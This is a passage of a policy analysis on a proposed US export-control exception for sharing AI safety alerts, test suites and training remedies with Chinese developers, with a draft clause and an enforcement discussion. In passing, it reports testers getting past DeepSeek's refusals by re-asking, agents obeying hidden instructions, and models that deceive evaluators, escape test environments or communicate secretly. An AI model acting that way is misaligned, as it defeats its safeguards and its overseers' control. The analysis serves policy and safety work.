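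US companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChinaTalk, although it expects people to find ways around them. If the protections keep working, a method sent under an exception would be more likely to give Zhipu something it couldn't get by copying, so a leak would do more harm.

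### Do Chinese developers act on safety information?

Chinese officials share some of these concerns. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee, warns of models that deceive evaluators, improve themselves or escape from test environments. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework recommends that developers check safety during training but is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and releasing a model's weights may not count as offering a service.

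On 1 September, six days after the reports on the Hugging Face attack came out, China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about models that bypass their test environments. The timing doesn't prove that the reports prompted the call, but if they did, public information was enough to prompt it.

The companies' record is mixed. Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments, but by Anthropic's count few leading Chinese developers had published safety test results by 2025. Government tests are the closest evidence here to independent ratings, and their results for safeguards are mostly poor. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. But Fangcun found improvements in DeepSeek's newer model, which suggests the company may be acting on something it has learned. This evidence doesn't include the developers' own safety frameworks,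 which could show what each has promised to do when it learns of a new danger.

The pressure to raise funds also affects the answer. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, and Zhao notes that companies that must show growth to raise funds have a reason to release products sooner.

A 40 percent chance that the company acts therefore seems reasonable for a cheap precaution that protects the company itself, such as properly isolating its test agents. For a safeguard that delays a release or annoys customers, the chance may be closer to 10 percent, which would cut the benefit to 0.025 points.

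The chance that acting prevents the harm varies in the same way. Zhipu can stop a test if its agents might escape during it, but AISI points out that a developer can't monitor or ban hackers who use a model with public weights. Alerts about accidents therefore look better in this calculation than defences against misuse.

### Does a smaller US lead add risk?

People who want to protect the US lead argue that who builds the most capable AI matters as much as how safely they build it. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and strengthen its military. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Sacks has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "really, every month counts".

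Time also helps defenders. AISI treats the gap as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the gap is seven months, a leak that shortens it by one month removes a seventh of that time.

The gain might also compound. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of US models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. A leak that gains them a month now could then be worth several months later. Anthropic and CNAS both want tighter controls, and Anthropic would profit from them, but the point about preparation time doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

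The strongest counterargument is that an extra month matters less to a follower than it seems to. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers advance largely by following US ones, so if US developers held their models back for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. On that view, the United States would not need every month of its lead to slow down for safety. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that the gap will stay about the same size because Chinese companies pay around 60 percent more than US companies for computing power and spend about a quarter as much on chips. If chips determine the gap, the advantage from a leaked method should fade.

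Some people go further and see a large lead as a danger in itself. The Institute for Law & AI commentary described earlier argues that equal progress would preserve the balance of power. George Chen, a partner at a US advisory firm, says China regards American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If China expected to be shut out, it might take more risks to catch up. But a narrower gap would also give US developers more reason to hurry, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

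The argument for protecting the lead is stronger for hacking, where analysts can measure the gap and defenders can use the time, than as a general claim that each month prevents a catastrophe. The disagreement over the lead's value hardly matters for an alert, because losing six days makes little difference on either view. It could change the result for an alignment method, because the break-even point of 0.08 points is well within the range of informed people's estimates.

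### Do safer models reach users sooner?

As with the warhead locks, a fix can encourage wider use. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety advances could make a system more suitable for deployment. If Zhipu's agents stopped obeying hidden instructions, banks and ministries might buy them earlier and give them more access. The sales would also help pay for the next model.

The formula can include any increase in use that results from a safety fix. In the illustration, acting on the information halves the chance of harm. If the fix also leads to 20 percent more use, and harm rises in proportion to use, the remaining harm is 60 percent of the original instead of 50 percent, and the benefit falls from 0.1 to 0.08 points. Use would have to double to cancel the benefit.

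Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite its weak safeguards, so better ones would not have brought the release forward. The worry that better safeguards would speed up adoption is more serious for customers who do wait for reliability, such as hospitals and armies. There is little good evidence on how often safety problems delay Chinese products.

### Is trust worth counting?

Bucknall and colleagues note that rivals sometimes cooperate to reduce uncertainty, as when the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. Supporters of sharing hope that small exchanges will make larger ones possible. This effect can enter the formula as a higher chance that the recipient acts. If a record of honest alerts raised that chance from 40 to 50 percent, the benefit would grow from 0.1 to 0.125 points.

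Experts disagree about how much to expect from the planned government channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires both countries to accept that they are vulnerable, but not to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the channel was feasible but doubted whether the two sides would use it well, and expected little change in how hard companies compete. The record is discouraging. In 1999, after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

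Sun's argument suits alerts, because a recipient can act on a warning out of self-interest. If sharing a method fails the calculation before trust is considered, it would be unwise to rely on trust to justify sharing it. Trust can also fall, as it did between the United States and China over the nuclear laboratories in 1999. Officials who already accuse Zhipu of copying US models might well blame a safety exchange for Zhipu's next big improvement, even if the exchange contributed nothing.

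## Defining the category and policing it

The calculation favours sending incident alerts and makes many training methods look doubtful, so an exception needs wording that admits alerts and keeps those methods back. BIS could define the permitted material by the sender's purpose, by a closed list of contents, by a test of whether it would make a model more capable, or by who receives it. Three items, each addressed to Zhipu, show where these definitions go wrong:

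- an incident alert: the invented OpenAI notice from July, with detailed precautions but no steps to reproduce the attack
- an agentic test suite: the complete suite for the simulated network attack, including the worked solution
- a training remedy: an unpublished method, with its data and settings, for training agents to ignore instructions hidden in documents

On the evidence so far, a good definition would admit the alert, exclude the suite and leave the remedy to individual approval.

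### Four definitions, three items

A definition by purpose would cover anything sent to prevent harm from AI. BIS relied on purpose in its cyber rules, but here a purpose test would cover all three items. An engineer who sends Zhipu the whole suite may want safer models in Beijing, but Zhipu could still train on the tasks. BIS would also struggle to prove bad faith against a company that sent a valuable training method, because the method does improve safety.

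What a closed list covers depends on how finely BIS divides the material. The suite would qualify under an entry for "evaluation protocols" but not under one for "thresholds and the reasons for them". Thurnherr expects that splitting her own categories further would leave fewer unclear cases. But no list can anticipate everything. If BIS listed the signs of a dangerous behaviour but forgot the precautions, the alert would have to omit its most useful part until the rule was amended.

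A capability test looks the most accurate because officials fear capability leakage, but it is also the hardest to run. Suppose BIS wanted to know whether a method would raise a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 32 to 40 percent, the example used earlier for a leak of about a month. A tester who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm would need about 560 independent attempts with the method, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks. The tester might also measure the wrong thing, as standard tests would have done with InstructGPT. And the test could let through a worked solution with attack code, which may not improve a strong model but could still help a criminal.

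A definition by recipient is easy for the sender to apply, but it treats a warning and a test suite alike. Unless BIS approves Zhipu to receive everything, Zhipu misses the alert. Approving only independent evaluators such as Fangcun would reduce the risk that a developer trains on the suite, but Fangcun can't isolate Zhipu's test agents.

| Definition | Incident alert | Agentic test suite | Training remedy |
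|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's purpose | Admits | Wrongly admits | Wrongly admits |
| Closed list | Admits, but may cut a useful detail | Excludes, if the entries are narrow | Excludes |
| Capability test | Admits, perhaps too late to help | May wrongly admit | May wrongly admit |
| Recipient, Zhipu approved | Admits | Wrongly admits | Wrongly admits |
| Recipient, Zhipu not approved | Wrongly excludes | Excludes | Excludes |

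The closed list produces the fewest errors, and BIS can correct an omission more easily than a leak. The other definitions can still supplement it in limited ways. A purpose condition would stop a company from using a listed item to make a commercial deal more attractive, and a recipient condition would keep material from known military-intelligence users. Officials could run a capability test once, when they consider adding a new kind of material to the list, so that senders wouldn't have to run one before every message.

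### An illustrative clause

A short version might read:

> **(a) Permitted material.** To prevent serious harm from an AI system, a person may send the following unpublished EAR99 material, in writing and without a licence, to a developer of AI models in China, including one on the Entity List:
>
> (1) a description of an incident or near miss, the conditions that led to it, its signs, and precautions against a repeat;
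>
> (2) a general description of an evaluation, its scores, its threshold and the reasons for that threshold;
>
> (3) a description of how a model acts against its developer's intentions, how to detect this, and whether a remedy worked;
>
> (4) answers to the recipient's questions about this material or about published safety research.
>
> **(b) Exclusions.** Paragraph (a) does not cover model weights, source code, training recipes, test tasks and their solutions, elicitation methods, or hazardous details. A training recipe is any combination of data, rewards, settings and steps that would let a competent engineer change a model's behaviour without substantial further research. Hazardous details are those that give practical help in carrying out an attack or making a weapon.
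>
> **(c) Restricted uses.** Paragraph (a) does not apply if the sender knows, or has reason to know, that the material is for military-intelligence use.
>
> **(d) Notice and records.** The sender must give BIS a copy within five working days and keep a record for five years.
>
> **(e) Expiry.** This section expires after two years unless BIS renews it.

The limit to EAR99 material, which comes from the 2020 standards rule, keeps the clause from releasing anything on the Commerce Control List, such as controlled attack tools or information about dangerous pathogens. If BIS put evaluation methods on that list, it would have to amend the clause on the same day, or much of the clause would stop working. The clause refers to the Entity List because most of this material can already go to an unlisted company.

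The clause excludes weights because a sender might otherwise attach a model to a finding, such as a small one trained to deceive for study, and the recipient could then train that model further. The clause has to name weights because BIS's older control on them was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally rescinded in a rule released on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

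Excluding source code has a greater drawback, because Zhipu would receive a description of the signs that agents are communicating secretly but not the software that looks for them. The exception omits code because an official can read a two-page alert in minutes, whereas a large body of code can contain useful methods that neither the official nor the sender notices. Developers can still publish detection software if they want Chinese companies to have it.

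The exclusion for training recipes will cause the most arguments. The exception would cover a description such as "train the agent on examples in which it ignores planted commands", but not the recipe, meaning the examples, reward and settings. The California researcher from the earlier example could explain a step in a published remedy to Zhipu's engineers, or point out that they had skipped one, but couldn't design a new version for them. In a real exchange of emails, explaining and designing would be hard to tell apart, and a careful researcher would probably stop before giving the most helpful answer.

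Paragraph (a)(2) allows scores but not transcripts. A transcript shows how the model did something, whereas a score of 28.5 steps out of 32 shows only that it is possible. But Thurnherr warns that even evaluation results can steer a competitor toward research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

### Checks before release

The lightest check is self-classification, in which the sender decides whether the clause applies. Companies already classify many of their own exports, and it's the only check fast enough for an urgent alert. Its weakness is that the company deciding whether something may be sent also has a reason to send it.

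Notifying BIS adds a second reader without adding a delay. It would also give BIS a record of who sent what, to whom and how often, which it never gathered for the standards exception. The drawback is that a company must give the government details of its own accidents. After the June letters to Anthropic, some companies would rather send nothing. BIS could promise not to restrict a model because of what a notice contains, but officials would find that promise hard to keep if a notice described a serious danger.

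A technical body should advise BIS before it grants a licence for anything outside the clause, such as the suite or the remedy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now renamed, has run tests of this kind and can tell better than a licensing officer when a description reveals an elicitation method. But it no longer publishes its research, so outsiders couldn't judge its decisions.

Any advance review also needs a rule for missed deadlines, which are a practical concern given BIS's recent record. If unanswered requests are approved by default, an overloaded office will let through information that should stay controlled. Refusing them by default would turn the exception into a licence requirement in practice.

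### BIS's staff and workload

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the average application took 62 days, up from 38 in 2023, and the law requires BIS to resolve each one or refer it to the President within 90 days. If OpenAI's July alert had needed a licence, an average wait would have ended 26 days after the public reports.

Some applicants wait much longer, with applications pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). The council speaks for companies that want more licences, but other accounts also describe problems at BIS. The agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. In WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic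 tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former employees told NPR that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screens every application because of a fear of making a wrong decision.

Part of the delay is built into the licensing process. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that BIS may refer an application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation, and that disagreements go to one committee and then, if necessary, to a second. An application involving Zhipu would also probably be refused. BIS granted only 16 new licences for Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

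More money for BIS may not help. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, up from $235 million enacted for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in the request about the licence backlog or better guidance. The request would fund 290 new enforcement agents and 38 engineers who would serve as expert witnesses. BIS had not produced a long-term staffing plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

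There is a shortage of engineers who can recognise a training recipe in a safety notice. Assigning a few of them to licensing instead of trials would make the clause much easier to police. The number of notices would hardly matter, since even 300 a year would equal about 1 percent of the licence applications.

### After release

The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years after an export or the end of the related transaction, and to produce them when BIS asks. Under the clause, a useful record would contain the exact text sent, the names of the recipients, and a short note from whoever decided that the text was not a recipe or a hazardous detail. BIS could then check a sample of notices against the companies' files for attachments that never reached the government.

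The Export Control Reform Act allows an administrative penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. These sums were designed for goods. A free memo has no transaction value, so the fixed amount would apply, and a large developer would barely notice it. The developer would worry far more about an order barring it from exporting or the prosecution of an employee. Those threats would also make an honest engineer nervous, so BIS should reserve them for concealment and respond to promptly reported, good-faith mistakes with a warning letter. It sent 455 such letters in fiscal 2025.

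The time limit for bringing a case is five years. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has asked Congress to make it ten. A longer limit would suit cases over leaked information, since a leak may show up only in a later generation of models, but it would help little unless companies also had to keep records for ten years.

Suspension and expiry are better suited to mistakes in the rule itself. BIS could suspend the clause for one sender, one recipient or everyone. An expiry date would force officials to review the notices and decide whether the exchange had been worthwhile. Two years is already a long time in this field, and Thurnherr expects her own framework to need frequent changes.

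None of this controls what the recipient does with the information. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025 on how recipients used US exports, and it did nearly all of these checks after shipment. An officer can visit a factory and see whether a machine is there, but has nothing comparable to inspect after an engineer has read a memo, copied it, or used an idea from it to train a model. A sender can mark its documents by giving each recipient a slightly different text or planting a unique string that a model might later repeat. This could catch a careless recipient, but not one who rewrites the text.

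BIS might ask for more by following its November rule on data centres. In that rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers and to treat missing answers as a warning sign. A sender of safety material could likewise ask Zhipu who will see it. If the answer turned out to be false, the sender could stop writing to Zhipu, but the clause offers no stronger sanction.

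### What the Chinese state would see

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies that supply network products, including software, to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced these reports in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They found that the ministry shares them with China's national incident-response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft found that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and it considered the new rules a likely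 reason. Neither finding proves that hackers used a particular report, since the increase could have other causes and Microsoft could not see inside the Chinese system. But together they make it unwise to assume that only the people who fix software see a report.

The rules also affect whom companies tell first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. According to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with that business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. A Chinese developer that received a US alert would have that case in mind when deciding how soon to tell the ministry.

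Most AI incident data falls outside the 2021 rules. For example, a model's tendency to deceive its testers is not obviously a security flaw in a network product. But a weakness in a Chinese company's agent software is such a flaw, and an alert that revealed one could trigger the two-day reporting deadline. The alert might then help a state hacker before other users had a fix, which is another reason for the clause to exclude steps to reproduce an attack.

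A broader worry is China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, whose seventh article requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. US officials often cite it as proof that no Chinese company can keep a secret from the state. Lawyers engaged by Huawei argued that the law does not authorise agencies to make a company plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the government. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, also thinks critics overemphasise the statute, since the state has other ways to apply pressure.

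The two sides of this argument have similar implications for export policy. If the state can get the material whatever the statute means, a promise of confidentiality from either Zhipu or Fangcun is worth little. A sender should ask whether it would mind Chinese intelligence reading the message the same day. It would not mind in the case of the alert, but it would in the case of the suite, which contains a working attack.

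### Whether Chinese developers could reply

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, China would prohibit exports of six and require a licence for the other 17.

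The commerce ministry's accompanying statement, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), gives the aims as preventing AI technology from escaping control or spreading improperly and protecting normal international exchange. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, much as the EAR do. For restricted technology, the ministry promises near-automatic licences in several situations, including work on international standards and joint research that uses overseas resources. Its examples do not include confidential safety warnings to a foreign competitor, although the list is open-ended.

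The draft would treat the three items much as the clause does. An alert probably isn't a listed technology. A hacking suite might include one, because the draft prohibits some AI tools that generate malicious code and restricts some that find software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A training remedy for a leading model could need a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft covers both the weights and the training methods of any model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. Kimi K3 is over the size threshold. The rankings that count include safety performance, so a Chinese developer's training methods could become subject to the controls because its model ranked in the top ten for safety.

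China's draft is less strict about access. The commerce ministry does not count using a restricted model through an app or programming interface as exporting the model's technology, so American evaluators could keep testing Chinese models remotely. The June directive to Anthropic did treat foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export, though the US government later lifted those restrictions, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

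The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. The promised automatic licences are not yet in force either. But one part of the changes has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Within a week, a state media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续*. This suggests that registration is not yet much of an obstacle, at least for releases Beijing favours.

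The US clause shouldn't require an alert in return for each one sent, because Americans benefit if Zhipu contains its agents, whether or not it replies. Replies would still be good evidence when BIS decides whether to renew the clause. Officials would have to interpret silence carefully, though, because China's 2021 rules could forbid a reply. If Zhipu found an unpatched flaw in testing software that it and Anthropic both used, it could tell the software's maker but not Anthropic.
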